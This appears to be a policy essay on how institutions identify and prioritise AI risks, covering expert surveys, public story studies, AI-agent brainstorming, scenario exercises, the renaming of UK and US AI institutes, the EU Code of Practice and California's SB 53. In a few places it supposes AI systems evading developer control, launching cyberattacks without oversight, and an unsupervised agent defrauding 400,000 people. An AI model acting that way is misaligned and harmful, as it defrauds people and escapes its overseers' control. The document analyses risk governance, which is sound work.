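Experts disagree enough about which AI risks are most concerning that it matters who attends a workshop. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts which three of 24 risk areas concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by concentrated power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If a workshop invited five of these experts at random, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them had chosen weapons and cyberattacks.

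The results also depended on which experts answered. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th when specialists in each risk rated its severity, but eighth when the whole panel named its main concerns. The specialists may have known better, or the others may have noticed something the severity scale didn't measure.

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger (2023) tested a way to consult many more people than a workshop can hold. They asked residents of the European Union to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news five years ahead. They collected 156 stories and kept 119 after removing those that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot. Of these, 35 came from news consumers, 41 from content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 from people who worked in technology.

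All three groups wrote about lost jobs, fake news, inaccurate reporting and a more polarised public. Other harms came mostly or entirely from one group:

- News consumers wrote far more than the others about well-being, including depression.
- Technology workers raised most of the security problems, and only they described people losing control over AI.
- Only news consumers mentioned copyright.

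The last result is surprising because content creators have the most to lose if a company copies their work. People do not always name the harm an outsider would expect them to name.

These differences are weaker evidence than they look. Participants were instructed to choose a main character from their own group, so consumers were bound to write more about consumers. With around 40 stories per group, one or two more stories could have changed which groups seemed to notice a harm. The participants were mostly white and well educated, so the study may have missed larger differences between people with less similar lives.

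In a second study, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) analysed stories by 106 Americans, who could write about either good or bad effects of personal chatbots. Individuals benefited in 47 of the stories and suffered in 40, but only five stories described a benefit to society, compared with 26 that described harm to it. Participants found it much easier to imagine a chatbot helping someone lose weight or find confidence than improving a country.

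White participants described harmful effects in 59% of their stories, compared with 44% for other participants. Kieslich and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because the sample was small. Their method is more convincing as a way to find unusual ideas than as a way to compare groups. One participant imagined birth rates falling as people withdrew into conversations with chatbots. A workshop that voted on its main concerns would probably have dropped that idea, even if it deserved further study.

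The questions organisers ask can matter as much as their choice of participants. *Particip-AI* (2024) surveyed 295 members of the public about possible uses of AI. Answers about misuse and unintended effects most often concerned social and psychological harm (35.3%), including manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health, with economic harm close behind (32.5%). When participants were asked what would happen if the technology performed badly, economic harm came first (33.6%), and most of that was financial trouble. A company that asks only about misuse will hear less about customers' financial losses from system errors.

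MIT's AI risk repository already covers all of these main themes. The public mostly added a different sense of priority, which is more useful to an institution deciding what to do first than to one looking for a harm that nobody has listed.

### Brainstorming with AI agents

Researchers have begun to use AI agents for that search. Several rely on an exercise called a Futures Wheel, in which participants put a new technology in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next if people used it. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds, to move from immediate effects to distant ones.

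In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents do this for four products: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates someone who has died, and an imagined app for arranging one's own death. The people were 42 experts and 42 lay people who worked individually, some with the option of AI help. The agents were copies of a language model with different personas, and they repeated the exercise 30 times for each product.

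Outside experts judged 93% of the risks the agents raised to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society, compared with 24% of one set of risks that humans raised. However, the risks that experts raised seemed more likely to happen, and lay people raised more emotional concerns.

The agents had some help from their prompts, which defined the type of consequence to produce in each round. Different panels also rated the human and machine lists. Broad consequences can also be vague. Seven senior specialists examined the agents' risks for the three less mature products and considered only about 75% of them systemic. One doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion", and another dismissed data breaches as a problem with any AI. The specialists added 19 risks of their own. The agents produced almost nothing about the environment, so repeated runs did not remove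 every gap.

In September 2026, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to get less obvious ideas by changing how the agents communicate. Their system has three steps:

1. A language model starts with a few roles, such as developer and regulator. It then asks what other people each role would consider important, and adds them.
2. An agent plays each role and passes its ideas to the agents connected to it. Most connections join similar roles, but a few link distant groups.
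3. The system ranks the risks by who raised them. One version favours agents that connect groups which would otherwise be separate.

For a chatbot companion, the simulated product manager warned that it might not work with existing infrastructure, while the simulated parent warned that a user might rely on it so heavily that their social life failed to develop. Expert raters thought the parent's idea much more novel, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described that harm.

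Zhou and colleagues tested the system against 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in eight workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched risks on the machine-generated lists. The system missed the other 136, which is a good reason to keep holding workshops. The researchers then measured quality using only the matched risks, so their novelty scores cannot show whether the agents generated anything useful that the practitioners had missed.

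A second experiment more closely resembled how an institution might use the system. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, read a list of risks and then completed a Futures Wheel. Five teams read a list by the practitioners, and six read one of the same length by the agents.

| Average number of risks per team | After the practitioners' list | After the agents' list |
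|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-round consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-round consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All consequences | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| Human-computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Failures of the AI system | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The teams that read the agents' list named more risks in the later rounds, where slow and structural risks tend to appear. But eleven teams is a very small sample, and nobody rated whether the extra risks were plausible or important. Every team also had a list to read, so the experiment cannot show whether either list was better than none. It does suggest that the starting list influences the discussion, since the teams that began with the practitioners' risks named no failures of the AI system itself.

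La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model on a much larger scale. They gave it 2,078 tasks from an American government database of occupations and asked how an AI agent could cause harm in each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of scenarios from their own occupations, giving an average score of 4.03 out of 5.

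La Malfa and colleagues then built a taxonomy, starting with the categories that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues had developed from incidents involving generative AI. They added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with AI agents, and created new categories for any that did not fit. The final taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

Mistakes by agents accounted for 30.6% of the generated scenarios. Another 21.3% described workers gradually losing skills or no longer checking the agent's work, and nearly all of these involved an agent that assisted a worker instead of replacing one. Incident databases rarely capture these problems, so in this case the machine-generated list widened the set of risks considered.

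However, none of the 8,356 scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks. The researchers included that category only because they also looked at real incidents, so the language model had missed a type of harm that had already happened. Risks to the functioning of society made up just 0.4% of the scenarios, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to asking the model about one task at a time. A question about how an agent might fail an accountant is unlikely to produce a scenario about war.

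The percentages show what the model wrote, not how often these harms occur, but they are still useful for choosing a method. The scenarios included a slow harm that incident records tend to miss, and they lacked a kind of harm that the incidents revealed. An institution that has the resources for both methods should use both, then ask people who do the work what is still missing. Zhou and colleagues similarly insist that organisations use their agents to prepare for consultation with real people and never submit the output to a regulator in place of that consultation.

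### What imagining a future does to judgement

Agents and people can both produce a list of one-line risks, but a scenario requires its audience to picture events unfolding. *Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, describes the main purpose of scenarios as using stories to map how a technology might develop, so that people can spot risks and benefits early. Psychologists have found that imagining an event also changes how likely it seems.

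John Carroll showed this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the election.

Imagining an event can also affect behaviour. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) visited householders in Arizona who could soon get cable television. They told some about its advantages and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. An official who has spent a day in a cyberattack exercise might likewise be more willing to fund defences against such an attack,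 even if it has become no more likely.

Imagining a risk can also make it seem less likely if the risk is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought themselves more likely to catch it. Those given vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought themselves less likely to catch it.

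This could be a serious problem for slow and structural risks. Few people can picture citizens losing influence over their government through thousands of small decisions, though most can picture a hospital losing power. If the experiment's result carries over to AI, a workshop that asks officials to imagine gradual disempowerment could leave them less worried about it. Organisers might do better to describe one ordinary day late in the process, for example one when a minister discovers that nobody in the department can work without the software.

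Expertise does not remove these effects. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan considered detailed scenarios for each country's future. The specialists raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the totals came to well over 100%, as support theory predicts. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this than people with one big theory.

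In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied specialists in freight transport. After working with one scenario, the specialists changed their opinion of an investment according to how useful it would be in that future. After working with several scenarios, they preferred more flexible investments. This is the result scenario planners hope for, but the study recorded only the specialists' judgements, not what was later built.

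These experiments support using several scenarios to find preparations that would be useful in more than one future. They give much less support for using scenarios to judge which future is likely. Before Covid-19, British planners relied on one detailed pandemic scenario and wrongly treated it as representative of the rest.

### What AI exercises put in and left out

In autumn 2023, as the British government prepared for the Bletchley summit, its Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It built them from five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. In one scenario, highly autonomous systems do unintended damage. In another, companies automate so much work that the public turns against AI. The others involve widespread misuse, a very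 powerful system whose safety is in doubt, and AI that disappoints.

This broad set included job losses, which frontier frameworks leave out, and the disappointing scenario countered the assumption that progress must continue. The main limit was that the scenarios ended in 2030, which left little room for harms that take decades, such as a profession losing its skills as older members retire.

Although the scenarios were broad, the summit's plan for joint action covered only frontier AI. The scenarios may have informed officials in ways that were not made public. But an institution can imagine a wide range of futures and still choose a narrow agenda, especially when it has already chosen the summit's subject.

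In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, competing teams play governments and AI companies. They decide what to research, whom to cooperate with and how to respond to events, and facilitators work out the consequences. Shahar Avin, who co-chaired the 2017 workshop on malicious use, helped create the game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the teams often made the situation more dangerous. Players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust.

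The game covers structural risks, which both company frameworks and risk registers tend to miss. Players who act as governments and companies competing for powerful AI will learn a lot about races. But they are less likely to learn what happens to a patient, a job applicant or a country with no AI companies, because nobody plays those roles. So although the 43 games are good evidence of how people behave in a race, they do little to show that a race is the right frame.

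The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run exercises that begin with the crisis already under way. Participants play senior officials advising the US president. In the *Robot Insurgency* scenario, which RAND described in 2025, they face deadly cyberattacks and do not know at first whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or AI itself is responsible. Officials need this practice because the right response to a foreign government could be useless against AI agents that nobody controls.

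An exercise set in a crisis meeting is a poor way to examine how the crisis arose. Participants can debate whether to disconnect a data centre, but they cannot go back five years and stop hospitals from depending on it. Exercise Cygnus had the same limitation because it started in the seventh week of a pandemic. An organiser could add a second session, set several years earlier, in which the same officials decide what to buy, regulate or refuse.

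Few of these exercises have evidence that they changed a later decision. The accounts of Intelligence Rising and the RAND exercises rely on what facilitators saw and what participants said and did during play. A participant may report that the day was eye-opening and then return to the same budget and list of risks. The Futures Wheel sessions of 2026 had a comparison group, but researchers counted ideas, and nobody involved had the power to act on them. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) offers policymakers a guidebook for using written scenarios in assessments of systemic risk, which could make such exercises easier to repeat and compare.

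Britain's pandemic rehearsals are much better documented, and the records are not encouraging. Exercise Alice, the 2016 coronavirus rehearsal, widened participants' view, but the Department of Health never assigned the resulting actions to anyone.

A government could test whether its AI exercises widen the set of risks officials consider. It could ask participants before and after the exercise which risks they would spend money on, and put the same questions to colleagues who did not attend. A year later, it could check whether the risk register, the budget or anyone's duties had changed. This would cost little compared with the exercise itself, and the officials who run the next one would know whether to change the scenario or the follow-up.

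## Does attention to one kind of risk crowd out another?

When an exercise adds a risk to an institution's list, someone still has to find the time and money to work on it. Both sides of the AI debate fear that their concerns will be neglected. One argues that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, and the other that talk of present harms and benefits distracts them from catastrophe.

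### The distraction argument

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

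*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two steps: talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype and investment, and those effects draw attention away from the harms AI causes today. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry. Even if the worry did increase investment, people could still deal with current harms. But the paper accepts that some kinds of talk could distract, especially talk that concerns only systems that do not exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. The charge is therefore more convincing against particular speakers than against discussion of existential risk in general.

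*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found six speakers who made a version of the opposite charge, that people are complacent. They think that people have no gut sense of the danger because no catastrophe has happened yet, and that humanity will respond too late because it tends to respond only to immediate crises.

### Three experiments with news headlines

The best direct test of the first charge is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

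Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

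Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. "Significant" marks results that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
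|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (significant) | not asked | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (significant) | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
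| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last four rows would be negative, but only one figure is. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, by about 5% of the length of the scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study was larger and did not find this fall. Its margin of error was roughly 0.3 either way, so it could have missed a small fall but probably not one as large as the 0.42 in the second study.

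Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. This is a fair reading of the results, though the effects are small and people answered after seeing the headlines only once. Years of alarming news could affect them differently.

A rating scale also doesn't require participants to choose between risks, since they can give both bias and extinction a 9. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks, which is closer to a real trade-off, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The article doesn't report whether headlines about immediate harms or benefits lowered concern about catastrophe, so the claim that they make people complacent about it remains largely untested.

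The third study was partly a replication by the same researchers. In a related study, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on about a thousand people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and they wanted to know what motivates people, not whether one worry displaces another. Still, their result should reassure anyone who fears that talk of present harms will make the public complacent, because such talk seems better than talk of existential risk at getting people interested in governing AI.

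### Why institutions may behave differently

The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Hoes as saying that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. This caution is appropriate, particularly for institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence that long-term risks do not distract individuals from present ones, but leaves the question open for agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

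A person can worry about two risks at once, but a committee has to divide its meeting time between them. Staff time is limited too. Suppose a government team has 15 people studying weapons and five studying bias. If ministers become alarmed about weapons and move three people from bias to weapons, the work on bias shrinks by more than half, even if the ministers are as worried about bias as before.

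Alarm can also bring in new money. If the same ministers instead pay for ten more weapons specialists, the share of staff working on bias falls from 25% to 17%, although the same five people still work on it. Critics who look at shares will see crowding out, while the team's managers will say they have cut nothing. Both will be right about the numbers, but less work on bias gets done only in the first case.

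Britain's early spending on AI risk looks more like the second case. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), published by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, records testimony given that November by the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and two officials. The government had committed about £400 million to the new AI Safety Institute, or roughly £65 million a year. It had also set up a central risk function, a team that considered all AI risks, including those that arise from how widely people adopt the technology. The official responsible for AI regulation did not know that team's budget when asked.

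An official knew one body's budget but not the other's, which suggests something about priorities. But both bodies were new, so the money for frontier AI had not obviously come from anyone else. The central function had promised to publish an AI risk register about a year after the government's March 2023 policy paper, presumably the forerunner of the AI register that Dan Jarvis mentioned in 2026.

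### The British institute before and after its new name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. The institute's remit had changed from what officials told the Lords in 2023 and from the original aims that Meyer (2025) reported.

| Subject | Before | After |
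|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, as a risk from "the models themselves" |
| Crime | Not prominent | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Manipulation and public trust | Planned as part of tests for societal harms | Not mentioned in the letter, though research on persuasion continued |
| Bias | A partial focus | Not a focus; left to other government programmes |
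| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Not a focus |

Officials and their critics disagreed about whether this was a change. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Kyle said the work "won't change", while his department confirmed that the institute would no longer focus on bias. The 2023 evidence counts against Hogarth's claim, because an official told the Lords that year that the institute would test for societal harms and would need ethicists to do it, although Camrose did not know how many it had.

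Some research on society continued. In autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute featured three pieces of work on its home page: a study of the hacking abilities of open models, a partnership with Google DeepMind, and large experiments, published in Science, on how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion is a societal harm that foreign governments can exploit, so it fits a security remit much more easily than unfair hiring does. The home page is also weak evidence of how many people work on each subject.

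The institute's new crime team studies fraud and child sexual abuse, which are happening now. This does not fit the distraction argument, under which distant catastrophes would have displaced present harms. A better explanation is that Kyle favoured harms with an attacker. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety, which in English means preventing harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. The Center, an American advocacy group, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Loss of control is the exception, since Kyle kept it even though it needs no attacker.

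He may also have had political reasons. The announcement came days after JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit, and Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". If ministers dropped bias as a concern to please Washington or attract investment, people who worry about extinction are not to blame.

Bias was a deliberate exclusion under the test for blind spots, because Kyle gave a reason for leaving it out and assigned it to two other programmes. These were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance. Neither is an obvious replacement for a government team that tests leading models before their release. Ministers should say who took over both programmes when Kyle's old department closed in 2026.

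Civil society groups also objected to the institute's ties to defence. AI Now, an American research organisation, pointed to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and argued that using frontier AI for national security carries its own risks, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. An institute that works closely with defence agencies might be slower to examine how those agencies use AI, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

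The institute's need for access may also limit what it studies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute's work centers on seeing the most advanced models before release, and that it has no legal power to demand them. It relies on the companies' goodwill. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, but the arrangement gives it little reason to spend time on ordinary hiring software or on a harm that appears only after millions of people start using a model.

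### The American institute and "Super Intelligence"

In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI tests models for risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign AI systems, tracks international competition, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

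MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The task list partly supports both views, because testing continued but in an organisation that must also promote American industry.

The word "demonstrable" limits which risks are included, much like OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. The list of tasks mentions neither bias nor loss of control. A third priority could therefore displace the concerns of both sides of the distraction debate, as happened when negotiators weakened the drafts of the Paris summit statement. A year later, the government's interest in frontier models was still mainly about security. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June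 2026 letting federal officials vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developers agree.

On 29 September 2026 Trump went further with an executive order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). AI researchers usually keep that term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the new name also applies to programs that screen job applicants.

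The order has not changed which technologies federal law covers, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. Coverage could change, because Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). A definition limited to the most powerful systems could leave the hiring program outside future laws.

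So far the visible effects are mostly on vocabulary. NIST, the American standards agency, edited its main AI web page the day after the order. The page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department and the Department of Energy were using both the old and new terms on the same pages. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

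Calling AI "super intelligence" could still affect how people discuss risk. During a nationwide halt to flights in November, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether an AI error might be the cause. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, recounts that the secretary corrected the reporter's terminology before saying that he could not rule anything out. The larger problem is that the term is ambiguous. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, but he presumably does not want to ban software that sorts job applications. If one term covers both, officials will find it harder to write a rule for either. Nobody has yet shown that the order led an agency to add or drop a risk.

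### Evidence that would decide the matter for institutions

To find out whether one risk crowds out another, researchers would need to know how much staff, money and meeting time an institution gave each risk, in amounts as well as shares, for several years before and after its priorities changed. For the British institute, they would count the staff and publications on societal harms in 2024 and 2026, then check whether other parts of government had taken up any work it dropped. If total work on societal harms across government fell while work on weapons grew, that would support the claim of crowding out. Researchers would still need internal papers, or a comparison with similar institutes that kept their remits, to tell whether concern about catastrophe was the cause.

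New spending, such as Britain's £115 million for AI biosecurity and agent incidents, offers a simpler test of crowding out. The Treasury knows whether that money was additional or came from another programme. If it came from work on discrimination or jobs, critics would have a clear example. Testing the complacency charge would mean checking whether an institution that expanded its work on present harms also cut its testing for catastrophic ones.

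Newspapers and legislatures would be easier to study because their records are public. Researchers could count the articles and hours of hearings on each kind of risk for every month since 2022. They would have to allow for growth in total attention to AI, since two subjects can both get more attention while the total is rising. The most informative months would be those when the total stayed flat and one subject suddenly grew.

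## Who should fix the list: companies or the law?

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). That decision was the company's to make. Since then, the European Union, California and New York have each written a list of severe risks that the largest developers must address. People now disagree about how much of the list lawmakers should write. Companies know their models best and can revise a policy in weeks, but they also bear the cost of addressing every risk they include.

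### Europe's four mandatory risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out one way to comply. A developer that refuses to sign must still satisfy the Act. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the Code's safety work said they had assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

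Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how:

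1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. It also has to consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules.
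2. It analyses each risk, for example by asking how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and what might cause it.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

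The company then writes scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified, including the four mandatory ones.

The search begins with a broader set of harms than any frontier framework does, but the last step could remove many of them. An old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, so a company could reasonably conclude that bias is not specific to the most advanced models. Concentration of power is more likely to stay on the list, because a more capable model can replace more of the people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs.

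### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as one of six types of systemic risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. Signatories would have had to base their risk assessments on that list, as A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* explains. The drafters changed the list twice in the next four months.

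| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
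| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of control | No separate entry | Partly covered by loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Mandatory if illegal | Optional | An example to consider |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how the drafters chose its five mandatory risks. They considered whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, how quickly the harm could occur, and whether it was reversible. They also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. Discrimination does well on the last two criteria, since researchers have tested models for bias for years.

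Three months later the drafters made it optional. They seem to have relied on an argument described in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, that risks to human rights are not among the main risks arising from high-impact capabilities. But the second draft had applied the same condition and still included discrimination, so the drafters must have interpreted the condition more strictly this time or given it more weight. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* says they "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk.

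Civil society groups objected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the AI Act refers to international approaches that recognise bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as risks. CAIDP, a digital policy group that belonged to three of the four working groups, complained that the draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Others wanted less regulation. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, warned of regulatory overreach. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the draft for enshrining "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and for its possible effect on smaller developers.

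In their statement on the final text, the drafters do not mention discrimination. They refer to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and urge the Commission to apply the rules only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This is a defensible reading of the Act, and it explains why they kept manipulation on the list, since a more capable model may well be more persuasive but is not necessarily more biased.

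The final text is a partial compromise. A signatory has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list, but can then decide that the risk is not systemic. By the test for blind spots, this is a deliberate exclusion, because the drafters had a reason and other European laws cover discrimination. These include the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which mostly apply to particular products and the employers who use them. The second draft had also addressed the wider problem that one biased model could pass the same illegal pattern to many products built on it. Regulators who examine each product separately could miss the common cause.

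The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Even after this wide consultation, a few experts had to decide what "specific to high-impact capabilities" meant, and discrimination's place on the list depended on their answer.

### California's single-incident condition

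California put its list in a statute. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

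- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The single-incident condition can exclude very large harms. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent tricks 400,000 people into sending it $5,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold, and theft by false pretence is one of the crimes the law covers. But if each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $5,000, and the fraud is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

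An earlier version of the bill would probably have covered it. The July 2025 version allowed the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators later removed "scheme, or course of conduct". A lawyer could still argue that the agent's whole campaign was one incident, but the removed words would have made that argument easy. Legislators also lowered the victim threshold from 100 to 50, which makes the law look stricter, but the single-incident condition probably matters more for harm spread across many people.

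Other harms fall outside the definition for different reasons. If a model's bad advice about medicines killed two people a week for a year, the 104 deaths would not count, because they did not happen in one incident and because giving bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Legislators also narrowed the rule on cyberattacks. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, but the final law requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A $2 billion attack in which a criminal gang closely directed a model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even though the risk of criminals using AI is one of the main reasons companies test for hacking ability.

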